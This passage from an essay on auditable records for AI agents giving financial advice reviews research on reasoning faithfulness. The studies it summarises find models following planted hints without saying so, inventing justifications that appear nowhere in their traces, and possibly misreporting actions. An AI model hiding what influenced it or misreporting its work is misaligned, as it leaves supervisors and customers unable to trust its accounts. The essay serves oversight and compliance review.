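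Knowing who wrote a note can also help a reviewer decide which other notes to check. Berdahl and colleagues observed each doctor at two hospitals and found similar accuracy at both. With only nine doctors, this is only suggestive, but if a doctor's habits do carry over between hospitals, one invented examination is a good reason to check that doctor's other notes.

A human author can also answer questions about a rationale. A supervisor can ask the broker when the customer mentioned a guaranteed income, what exactly the customer said, and why a cheaper contract with the same guarantee wouldn't do. The broker has to answer partly from memory, and the supervisor can ask the customer the same questions separately. Such questioning can start from even an uninformative record. The hospital user in Porto who kept typing the same sentence could still have explained why they opened a particular patient's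 file, at least while the memory was fresh.

Questioning works best on facts about the case. It is much less useful for finding out what caused a decision, since the stocking shoppers were just as wrong when asked directly about position. It also takes time, so reviewers can do it for only a few files. A second signature does not show that anyone questioned the writer. In Berdahl and colleagues' study, both the trainee and a supervising doctor had signed the emergency notes, including the notes on examinations that no observer saw.

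## What an AI agent's record would contain and who is asking for one

An AI agent's record can combine entries that software logs automatically with statements that the model writes about its own decision. Automatic logging is possible because every file the agent opens and every message it sends passes through software that can keep a copy. By contrast, someone reading an emergency doctor's note can't tell whether the doctor looked in the patient's ears. Only the model's statements can misrepresent why the agent acted, because the logs don't include reasons, though they can be incomplete or badly set up.

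### Making the record

Suppose the brokerage's agent begins work on the annuity exchange. The software first logs the **inputs**: the firm's standing instructions, the customer's messages and every document the agent opens. It can do this by saving the agent's tool calls, the commands the agent sends to other programs. The log is good evidence of what the firm gave the model, but it can't show what the model picked up in training, such as a favourable impression of a well-known insurer.

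The record would next include the **standard** the agent applied. Software can attach the text of the rule and the firm's own procedures, with the dates of the versions in force. The model then writes how it applied them, for example that a seven-year surrender charge is acceptable because this customer has other savings.

The model also writes which **alternatives** it considered and why it rejected them, and a reader can partly check this account against the log. If the agent opened another contract's prospectus half an hour before it made the recommendation, it could have compared the contracts before choosing one, which a broker's memo seldom proves. But the agent may have opened the prospectus and given it no weight.

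A reviewer of a judgment-based decision most wants to read the **reasons for and against** it, which only the model, and no log, can supply.

Software logs the **action**. A firm should not rely on the model's summary, since an agent may report sending a document that it never sent. Comma Compliance has a commercial interest in the subject, but its *Are LLM tool calls business records?* rightly points out that a firm without the tool calls has only the AI's description of what happened.

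The **model version** and the **time** should also come from the system, because a model may report its own version incorrectly. A reviewer needs the version, the original inputs and the settings to run a counterfactual test. The test needs several reruns, because a model's output is usually partly random. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time a customer complains.

Finally, the firm **seals** the record so that nobody can change it unnoticed. One way is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store the hash elsewhere. *Control 3.11*, a compliance guide for firms that use Microsoft's Copilot, notes that the SEC's retention rule accepts an audit trail instead of storage that nobody can overwrite. Sealing would expose after-the-fact amendments like those ASIC found auditors recommending in Australia. But if the firm's software makes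 the agent rewrite a note until it passes an automatic check, and seals only the last version, the reviewer can't see the earlier drafts or what failed in them.

### Where the written reasons come from

A firm can take the model's reasons from the reasoning trace, from the explanation in the final answer, or from an account the model gives later if asked.

The trace has the advantage of being written before the recommendation. A language model produces each piece of text based on the text before it, so anything in the trace can influence the recommendation. The trace may also preserve things that a tidy note leaves out, such as an alternative the agent nearly chose or a remark about the firm's product list. But traces can be long and repetitive, and some developers give their customers only a summary, so the firm may never hold the original.

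The explanation in the final answer is much easier to use. The firm can specify its headings and length, and the broker and the principal read it before they sign. But if the agent recommends the exchange and then gives its reasons, those written reasons can't have influenced the recommendation, though the same considerations may have done so earlier. A firm can tell the agent to put the reasons first, but an agent that has already written a trace may have made its decision there.

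An account written later can address a question nobody anticipated, such as why the agent did not suggest exchanging only half the contract. A human broker would answer partly from memory. The model normally has no memory of the decision beyond what the firm stored, so it reads the file and infers what a sensible adviser might have thought, which a different model could also do. The answer may help a reviewer understand the case, but it is not a contemporaneous record.

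Firms usually keep only the explanation in the final answer, because their forms already have a space for it and it is the part they send to other people. A firm may also prefer not to hold the trace. According to National Law Review, documents that firms produce in an SEC examination may later turn up in enforcement actions or private lawsuits. A trace that mentions the firm's commission would be awkward to explain even if the recommendation was sound, and a reviewer would want to see it for the same reason.

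### A specimen for the annuity exchange

The record below contains what Rule 2330 requires and the technical entries described above. A is the old contract and B is the new one. The customer and the amounts are invented, but B's surrender period and the 1.25% mortality and expense charge in both contracts are typical, going by the SEC's *Variable Annuities An Introduction*.

| Part | Entry | Origin |
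|---|---|---|
| Action and time | Recommended exchanging A for B, 2.32 p.m., 13 October 2026 | Log |
| Model | Name, dated version, settings and the firm's standing instructions | Log |
| Inputs opened | Customer profile; chat of 12 October; statement for A; prospectuses for A and B; firm's product list, which marks B "preferred" | Log |
| Standard | Rule 2330, Regulation Best Interest, firm's annuity procedures of 1 July 2026 | Log |
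| Customer's finances | Age 71, retired, single filer in the 12% tax bracket. Income $38,000 a year, spending $50,000. A is worth $240,000 and is not in an IRA. Another $90,000 in savings and bonds; no life insurance | Customer profile |
| Customer's aims | Income for life to cover the $12,000 yearly gap; access to the remaining money in an emergency. Horizon over ten years; fairly low risk tolerance; 15 years' experience with funds. Needs $15,000 for a roof next year | Customer profile and chat |
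| What the customer was told | Surrender charges, tax penalty before age 59½, fees, cost of optional guarantees, insurance and investment parts, market risk | Chat log; model's summary |
| Expected benefit | B guarantees $12,000 a year for life, even if the investments run out | Model, from prospectus |
| Investments in B | Half in a bond fund and half in a stock index fund, to match the customer's risk tolerance | Model |
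| Surrender charge | None left on A. B's starts at 7% ($16,800) and falls by one point a year. The guaranteed income is exempt | Model, from prospectuses |
| Yearly fees | A: 2.05% ($4,920). B: 3.15% ($7,560), including 1.10% for the income guarantee | Model, from prospectuses |
| Lost benefits | A would pay heirs at least $260,000. B would pay only the remaining value, $20,000 less if the customer died today | Model, from prospectuses |
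| Exchanges in past 36 months | None at this firm. Asked in the chat about other firms, the customer answered "none" | Log |
| Alternatives | Keep A and withdraw $12,000 a year: cheaper, but the money could run out. Immediate annuity: probably a higher income, but the customer could not withdraw the money later | Model |
| Reasons for and against | For: the customer asked for an income that can't run out, and B covers the gap. Against: $2,640 a year in extra fees, a new surrender charge, a smaller death benefit, and payments that do not rise with prices. The guarantee outweighs these because nobody depends on the death benefit, and $75,000 in savings after the roof should cover emergencies | Model |
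| Firm's pay | About $14,400 at once from B, against $600 a year from A | Log, from commission schedule |
| Broker | Reviewed and signed, 14 October; complete application reached the supervisory office the same day | Person |
| Principal | Asked for an immediate annuity quote on 16 October. Approved the exchange on 20 October because the customer wanted to keep access to the money. Signed; deadline was 23 October | Person |
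| Seal | Hash of every entry and draft, stored separately | Log |

The principal could tell that something was missing by comparing the agent's written explanation with the log. The agent wrote that it had considered an immediate annuity, but the list of inputs contains no quote for one, so it had dismissed the option on general knowledge. A principal with only the explanation might well have accepted the claim.

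The "preferred" mark is harder to deal with because the log lists it among the inputs, but the model's reasons don't mention it. A principal might wonder whether the mark influenced the decision, though the agent could have seen it and ignored it. The record at least contains what an engineer would need to rerun the decision without the mark.

Some entries reflect what FINRA said when it introduced the rule. Handing over a prospectus would not ordinarily be enough to show that the customer had been informed, so the record includes the chat. If the customer held A in an IRA, the firm would have to justify B on grounds other than tax deferral, which the IRA already provides. Rule 2330 does not require the entry on the firm's pay, but a reviewer applying Regulation Best Interest would want it.

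The form also covers faults that FINRA has found. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Raises Concerns About Recommendations Of Variable Annuities And RILAs* (2026) lists firms whose procedures did not take customers' ages into account, and exchanges that did not fit the customer's objectives and time horizon. An agent would rarely leave those boxes empty, so the principal would do better to check the claim that $75,000 will cover emergencies, which might not be true if the customer needed a care home during the first seven years.

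### What already binds a firm that uses an agent

No US financial regulator has written a rule on what an agent's record must contain. The existing rules still apply, because FINRA and the SEC treat them as technology-neutral. If an agent drafts the annuity recommendation, the broker and the principal must still document and sign their determinations.

The principal can't pass that responsibility to software either. FINRA has allowed automated systems to help with annuity reviews since the rule began, but a principal must approve the system's criteria, audit and update the system, and review the exceptions it reports. If the criteria are deficient, the principal who relied on the system is responsible. The same would presumably apply if a firm used a second model to screen the first model's notes.

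SEC Rule 17a-4, as reproduced by FindLaw, also requires brokers to keep some records for at least six years and others, including business communications, for at least three. Investment advisers must keep theirs for at least five, according to InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer than* (2026). The surrender charge in the specimen lasts seven years, so a firm could lawfully delete some of the relevant material while the charge still applied to the customer.

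### What regulators suggest

FINRA comes closest to describing a record for agents. *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents' complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace or explain. It suggests that monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version a firm used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors. It also suggests that firms using agents may wish to consider how to track the agents' actions and decisions.

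These suggestions are optional and mostly about logs. A firm could follow all of them and still have no statement of why its agent preferred B. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, repeats the warning about traceability in a later FINRA article, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, and adds a disclaimer that the article creates no new requirements. The article describes six types of agents that firms are exploring, including ones for software development, fraud detection and trade execution. None is specifically for recommending investments to customers, though a conversational agent might do so.

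Firms are getting closer to that use. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, describes Morgan Stanley's plan to test assistants that talk to wealth management clients at any hour, analyse investments and suggest strategies. The bank said it would not let them make portfolio decisions on their own.

The SEC's most recent statement uses different vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so it doesn't change anyone's duties. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

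In October the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, which include super intelligence. Examiners will assess whether algorithms produce advice consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies, according to National Law Review. Dechert's *SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) lists liquidity needs, investment horizon and exit costs among the factors advice should consider, and all three bear on the annuity exchange.

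An examiner can answer the question about profiles by comparing the profiles with the agent's recommendations, without reading any rationale. Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026) describes how the SEC's staff plan to use AI themselves to find patterns in large data sets. This should make such comparisons easier.

The priorities tell firms what examiners will look at. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) carried a disclaimer that it, like all staff statements, had no legal force and created no new obligations. In 2023, the SEC proposed a binding rule on firms' use of predictive technology with investors, but withdrew it in 2025. Examiners can still ask a firm to show that it complied with existing rules, and WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) advises firms that use AI in recommendations to be ready to show how it fits their current compliance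 and supervision.

In February 2026 a public-private partnership involving the US Treasury published a risk management framework for AI in financial services. It adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and contains 230 control objectives, according to Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it. It is not binding either, though Taft thinks such guidance may become a standard for judging firms.

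The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents in March 2026. According to Saurack, it reinforces obligations to be transparent, maintain human oversight and design agents to comply from the start. The guidance covers agents that deal with consumers in any sector, so it would apply to a bank's chatbot as well as a retailer's.

### Are prompts and outputs records?

Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep communications relating to its "business as such", including internal memoranda. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has said whether that includes what employees type into an AI system and what they get back, and whether firms may delete an agent's intermediate work depends on the answer. Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* sets out the arguments.

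One argument against this is that a prompt is a command to a machine, more like a search query or a spreadsheet formula than a message to a colleague. Another is that some prompts, such as one about drafting a compliance policy, are too remote from the firm's securities business. The second argument has looked weaker since February 2026, when a court rejected a similar claim by Arete Wealth Management about text messages, some of which concerned compliance.

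On the other side, a prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may review it, and FINRA already treats a chatbot's messages to investors as the firm's own communications. Diamond and Sheridan also argue from the rule's purpose. If firms could discard these exchanges, employees could hide how they reached a decision, including any shortcuts they took.

The argument from purpose seems to me strongest when an agent makes the recommendation, because the exchanges may be the only contemporaneous evidence of how the agent reached it. The wording of the rule fits less well, because much of an agent's working passes between programs, with no employee at either end. The agent's message to the customer is plainly a communication, and Comma Compliance argues that a tool call that emails a client probably is too. A reasoning trace is the most doubtful case, because it may have no recipient at all.

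In the meantime, lawyers are telling firms to treat logs of prompts and outputs as business records, and Saurack reports that firms are starting to do so. Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC is unlikely to seek large penalties over the issue under its present leadership, but later leadership could take a different view of logs that firms had already deleted.

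## Whether language models state the reasons that moved them

A firm that keeps everything its agent read and wrote still has to decide how far to believe the agent's stated reasons. Researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's decision, so they change something the model reads or writes and check whether its explanation fits the effect on its answer. They have found that models often leave out a factor that changed their answer, and do so more often in final answers than in reasoning traces. But some experiments show that a model's explanations help people predict its other decisions.

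### Planting a hint

The most common test plants a hint in a question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a trace before answering and which anyone can download. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is C.
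3. Count the model as influenced only if its answer changed to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the traces of the influenced answers acknowledge the hint.

The result is a rate:

Faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The calculation leaves out answers that the hint didn't change, because a model that ignored the hint has no influence to disclose. Young used 498 exam questions and obtained 10,276 influenced answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 7,161 of the traces (69.7%) as relying on the hint.

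If a hint changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out something that mattered. A trace that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences, since the test covers only the planted hint. Some answers may also have changed by chance, because Young asked each question only once with each hint.

By Young's account, Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed the bias without mentioning it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models. When a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An agent that learned in training to exploit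 a feature of its cases might therefore almost never mention that feature.

The 12 models Young tested scored between 39.7% and 89.9%. Size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The model version and the grading also differed.

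The rate of acknowledgment also varied by type of hint. For each type, the table gives the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledged the hint, first as Claude judged it and then by a more lenient method that combined pattern matching with a panel of three models.

| Hint | What the prompt adds | Claude's judgment | Patterns and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
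| Sycophancy | A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags that contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | A claim that the automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's figures, models acknowledged suspicious hints more often than social ones. Young suggests that their training may encourage them to flag ethical violations, and cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The "preferred" mark in the annuity example looks more like helpful product information than a stolen answer key, so these results give little reason to expect an agent to mention it.

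### The trace and the final answer

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words associated with each hint. On average, 87.5% of a model's traces contained such a word, compared with 28.6% of its final answers. The follow-up paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), sorted 10,506 influenced cases by where the words appeared:

| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
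|---|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

One extreme case was GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces contained the words in 93% of its 819 influenced cases and whose final answers never did.

The gap is a concern for a firm that files only final answers, but much of it arises because many of the models' final answers gave no reasons at all. Young read more than 60 of the cases, and in most of those from models with a large gap, the final answer was just a letter, such as "C". No supervisor would accept that as a rationale, so the 28.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often a full note would disclose an influence.

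The word search probably also overstates how often the traces mention the hints. Its search terms included "consistent" for the consistency hint and "source" for the metadata hint. A trace thousands of words long could easily contain either word while discussing physics or history. The 69.7% from Claude's stricter reading of the traces is a safer figure.

The cases in which the model wrote out a justification are more relevant to a filed note. In one, a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported answer B. The hint pointed to D, and the model chose it. Its final answer explained that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to encrust the catheter. According to Young, this explanation appeared nowhere in the trace. A reader with only the final answer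 would have seen a plausible medical argument and no sign of the hint. Young does not report how often models invent justifications like this.

In one trace, GPT-OSS-120B planned not to state that an option was false, "to avoid confusion". Young treats this as direct evidence that the model planned what to conceal. The model could also have just been trying to write a tidy answer. Either way, the reader would not learn about the conflict.

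Some models carried much more over into their final answers. In Young's first study, words associated with the hint appeared in 72.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and 79.9% of Qwen3.5-27B's. So a large gap isn't inevitable, and a firm could reasonably ask for this figure before choosing a model.

### Asking the model afterwards

A supervisor who suspects an undisclosed influence could ask the agent about it. Mehta (2026) tried this in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* as part of 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the planted hint in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4%.

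Mehta's figures don't establish the paper's conclusion that the models deliberately left the hints out. The 20.7% covers every trial with a hint, including those where the model ignored it, so it isn't comparable with Young's rates. By Mehta's counts, models didn't mention the hint in about 3,000 trials of the main experiment, but they followed it in only 382 of those, and a model that works out the right answer has little reason to mention a wrong hint.

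The 99.4% is also doubtful, because the follow-up question implies that there was a hint, and the model could find it by rereading the original question. Mehta acknowledges that the wording may have led models to say yes. Mehta counts 317 cases in which a model followed the hint and then denied it. That is far too many to be consistent with the 99.4%, unless those models said they had noticed the hint but denied that it influenced them.

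Telling models beforehand that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100% in the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials where there were none. In a separate comparison, correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the same instruction, and models followed the wrong hints more often. Mehta didn't give each group the same questions, so harder questions may explain part of that fall, but they are less likely to explain the false reports.

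In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models' explanations of answers whose cause the researchers had written themselves. They asked three models for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. At the start of the model's trace, they inserted a first-person reason for leaving that item out. Some reasons were absurd, such as hating Einstein for being human, and others were plausible, such as that pseudoscientists had misused his name.

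The usual item appeared in more than 99% of lists before a reason was inserted and in only 7–44% afterward, depending on the model and the type of reason. When asked why the item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in 1–18% of cases if it was absurd and 14–71% if it was plausible. Otherwise they gave an unrelated one, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

These rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question after every altered run, including runs where the item was still in the list. It is also strange to expect a model to acknowledge an absurd reason planted by somebody else as its own. Still, the models often didn't mention even plausible reasons, so a supervisor shouldn't rely on an agent's later account of an annuity exchange.

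### Corrupting the written reasoning

A reasoning trace can list sensible reasons that had no effect on the answer. To test for this, researchers alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. They found that answers depended on the trace much more on some tasks than on others.

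Saffarini's *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a version of this test on eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Saffarini inserted four types of error into each model's reasoning on 30 problems, which gave 1,320 trials. In each trial, the model had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch. The pooled faithfulness score was 56.1%. The newest models scored 67–69%, and the smallest scored 35–42%.

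When Saffarini asked the models whether a corrupted trace contained an error, they detected the error in only 1.5% of trials, or 4.1% with a hint. Detection appeared to exceed 95% when the reasoning followed a "Step 1, Step 2" template, but only because the models could then find the error by matching text.

If the answer changes along with the planted error, the model relied on the reasoning. An unchanged answer could mean that the model ignored the reasoning, or that it detected and corrected the error. The low detection rates make correction less likely here, though a model could correct an error that it can't identify when asked.

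The corruption test can't show that the reasoning is complete. An agent's advice might depend on every line it wrote about surrender charges and also on the "preferred" mark, which it never mentioned. The test also can't assess an explanation written after the recommendation, since that text can't have affected the recommendation.

Traces should be more informative when a model can't do the task without writing out the steps. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, cite a related distinction by Emmons and colleagues between reasoning that works as computation and reasoning that works as rationalisation. The agent may well need to write down intermediate sums to add up seven years of fees and a falling surrender charge, and a planted error would then change the total. But it doesn't need to write out steps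 to decide whether a guaranteed income is worth that total, which is the part of the decision a supervisor most needs to check.

### Predicting what the model would do in another case

A more practical test is whether an explanation helps readers predict the model's behaviour. If the agent recommended an exchange because the customer wanted a guaranteed income, a reader should expect different advice for an otherwise identical customer who doesn't want one. Researchers can check that prediction with a counterfactual test.

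Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models made yes-or-no decisions about short profiles, for example of employees who might leave their jobs. For each profile, the researchers found another in the same data that differed in at most two features. A separate model then predicted the decision on the second profile, first without the explanation of the original decision and then with it. The researchers scored the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

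Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 74.0% to 81.4%, which is 28% of the possible 26-point improvement. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. The result held with different predictors, and with traces instead of final explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran a similar before-and-after comparison that included human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

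This is the best evidence that a model's stated reasons are worth reading. But depending on the model, roughly 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, even though the numbers were still equal.

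The gain also depends only partly on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones written by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. In all five families, the substitutes were at least about nine-tenths as useful as the originals. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining difference, which is statistically reliable and suggests that models have some inside knowledge of their decisions. But most of the benefit came from a sensible account of how someone might decide such a case, which an outsider could also write. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explained their own choices in much the same way.

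Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reached a less favourable result with messier material. They had one model search another's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour. The first model then edited the prompt in several ways and reran each version to find out what caused the behaviour.

In one case, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model picked it in 30 out of 30 runs, and its trace attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in 4 out of 30. The stocking shoppers may have made a similar mistake about the effect of position.

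Karvonen and colleagues tested two models' explanations in this way and found that they didn't help predict the effect of an edit unless the models had first been trained to explain themselves. Even then, the explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because of the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used tidy profiles with a fixed set of features, whereas Karvonen and colleagues deliberately searched for odd behaviour and mistakes, which are presumably harder to explain.

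An annuity recommendation resembles both cases. The customer's age, income and time horizon are like the tidy profiles, so the agent's reasons might predict fairly well how it would treat a customer with a shorter horizon. The order or marking of entries in a product list is more like the position of a cartoon in a list, so the agent's reasons might be a poorer guide to its effect.

Prediction scores are averages, so they can't show whether a particular note is faithful. Rerunning that customer's case with an edited input is a more direct test, though it covers only the inputs that someone thought to edit. Karvonen and colleagues' full investigations cost about $1–2 each, so a firm could afford to examine many files.

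### Why the measurements disagree

The percentages depend on what researchers count as disclosure. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers. Pattern matching alone classified 74.4% as faithful. Adding the panel of three models raised this to 82.6%, while Claude's judgment gave 69.7%. The method also changed how the 12 models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel method and seventh under Claude's.

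These two methods' rates differed most for the professor's opinion, by 43 percentage points. In 883 of the cases with that hint, the panel method accepted a trace that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened only twice. Claude was supposed to check whether the hint was a reason for the answer, while pattern matching needed only a mention. A note that names the firm's product list among the documents consulted would pass the weaker test, but a supervisor couldn't tell from it that the list mattered.

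Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model has to compress an enormous computation into a few paragraphs, so it will always leave something out. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints more often when they could generate more text, and in some settings the rate reached 90%. A hint can also influence the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it. For instance, a professor's opinion might prompt the model to write arguments for C, and those arguments might then lead it to answer C.

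These are good reasons not to treat a missing hint as proof that the rest of a trace is false. They are less reassuring to a compliance reviewer, because the agent's note could give several true reasons for the exchange and still omit the firm's product ranking, the one factor where the firm has a conflict of interest.

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because better models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

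Researchers can also look for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic did this in its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, for instance to study whether the model had recognised a test without writing that it had. But Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic mostly presented such findings with caveats. They tested three tools for reading activations and found that none helped a strong model predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the transcript alone.

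Li and colleagues instead intervened on a model while it checked code for security flaws. When they suppressed a pattern of activation associated with identifying a flaw, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed a random pattern. This is some evidence that what the model wrote about flaws reflected its computation, but the effect is modest. An outside firm usually can't repeat the experiment on a commercial model because it can't access the model's activations.

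It is unclear whether newer models are more faithful. The newest models in Saffarini's study did best, and the later DeepSeek and Qwen models in Young's study outscored earlier ones from the same families. Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among commercial models, and little benefit from letting them reason for longer. These studies tested explanations from models that all predate autumn 2026, so a firm buying an agent now would have to test it.

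### What this means for the filed record

Li and colleagues distinguish four things a reviewer might see: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version of the trace such as the developer's summary, and the explanation written for users. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A summary might omit that the agent nearly recommended keeping the old annuity, and the final explanation, which is what firms mostly file, might then present exchanging it as the obvious choice.

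Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 50% chance that the "preferred" mark influenced the agent, and that an uninfluenced agent would never mention it. If influenced agents fail to disclose such influences in 30% of traces, as Claude judged in Young's study, a trace that doesn't mention the mark should lower the supervisor's estimate to about 23%. If they fail to disclose them in 71% of final answers, as the word search suggests, a final answer that doesn't mention the mark should lower it only to about 42%.

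The second figure is too pessimistic for a note that must contain reasons, because it includes the one-letter answers. Using DeepSeek-R1's rate for final answers would lower the estimate to about 22%, close to the estimate for the trace. The supervisor therefore needs to know how the particular model behaves, preferably from a test with an influence similar to the product list.

A note that does mention the mark is more informative, as long as nobody prompted the agent to look for influences. Mehta's false reports suggest that if a compliance department added a box to the form asking the agent to list anything that could have affected its recommendation, the agent would often fill it in whether or not anything had affected the recommendation.

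## Tests of stated reasons in financial and medical decisions

Most experiments with planted hints used exam questions with one right answer. Researchers have also tested models on decisions closer to those that judgment-based standards cover, such as recommending investments, approving loans and triaging emergency patients. All of these studies measured what influenced the models' decisions, but only some compared it with the reasons the models gave.

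### Investment advice that follows risk tolerance

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models base investment advice on all the client facts that matter to suitability, including age, income and time horizon. They generated 1,000 fictional clients and varied the characteristics almost independently of one another, so that older clients, for example, were no richer on average than younger ones. Four OpenAI models chose a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products and wrote a rationale for it.

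To find out what the portfolios depended on, Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted how much of each portfolio went into each type of investment. They then calculated how much of that model's predictive weight came from each client characteristic. The table gives the weight of self-reported risk tolerance when the models had no web search.

| Model | Stocks | Bonds | Cash and savings |
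|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 74.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 57.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.9% | Below 29.8%; liquid assets came first |

Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should depend on many factors comes to depend on one or two. They measure it by squaring each factor's fraction of the total weight and adding the squares, so the score is 1 if a single factor has all the weight. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks.

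The paper somewhat overstates the result for the newer models. It puts risk tolerance's weight at 57–88% across most models, but only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano fall within that range. It also concludes that liquidity contributed little, yet liquid assets affected GPT-5.4's cash recommendations more than any other factor did.

Some dependence on risk tolerance is sensible, since a cautious client should usually hold more bonds. Ross and Lo acknowledge that Fieberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of models and considered it broadly appropriate. They reply that suitability also depends on whether a client can afford losses, and that a single questionnaire item is an unreliable guide even to a client's willingness to take risks. That seems right for a retired customer who claims to enjoy risk but will need the money for a care home in two years. However, the method averages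 over all clients, so a factor that is decisive for a few would get little weight. Ross and Lo also didn't test human advisers, who may rely on the same questionnaire item.

Ross and Lo prompted each model to explain how the client's profile drove its allocation, but they did not check these rationales against the factors they had measured. They had two other models compare rationales written with and without web search. The judges found GPT-5.4 Nano's web-search rationales better tailored to the client in 87% of comparisons. Yet web search increased the average overlap between Nano's portfolios for different clients from 0.33 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the judges preferred the web-search rationales for depth in 85% of comparisons, while the weight of risk tolerance in its stock allocations rose from 53.5% to 62.5% with web search.

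Some of this convergence may be legitimate, because current interest rates are the same for everyone. But the advice became more uniform even though the rationales looked more personal. A supervisor reading one file at a time would notice the better rationale and miss the convergence.

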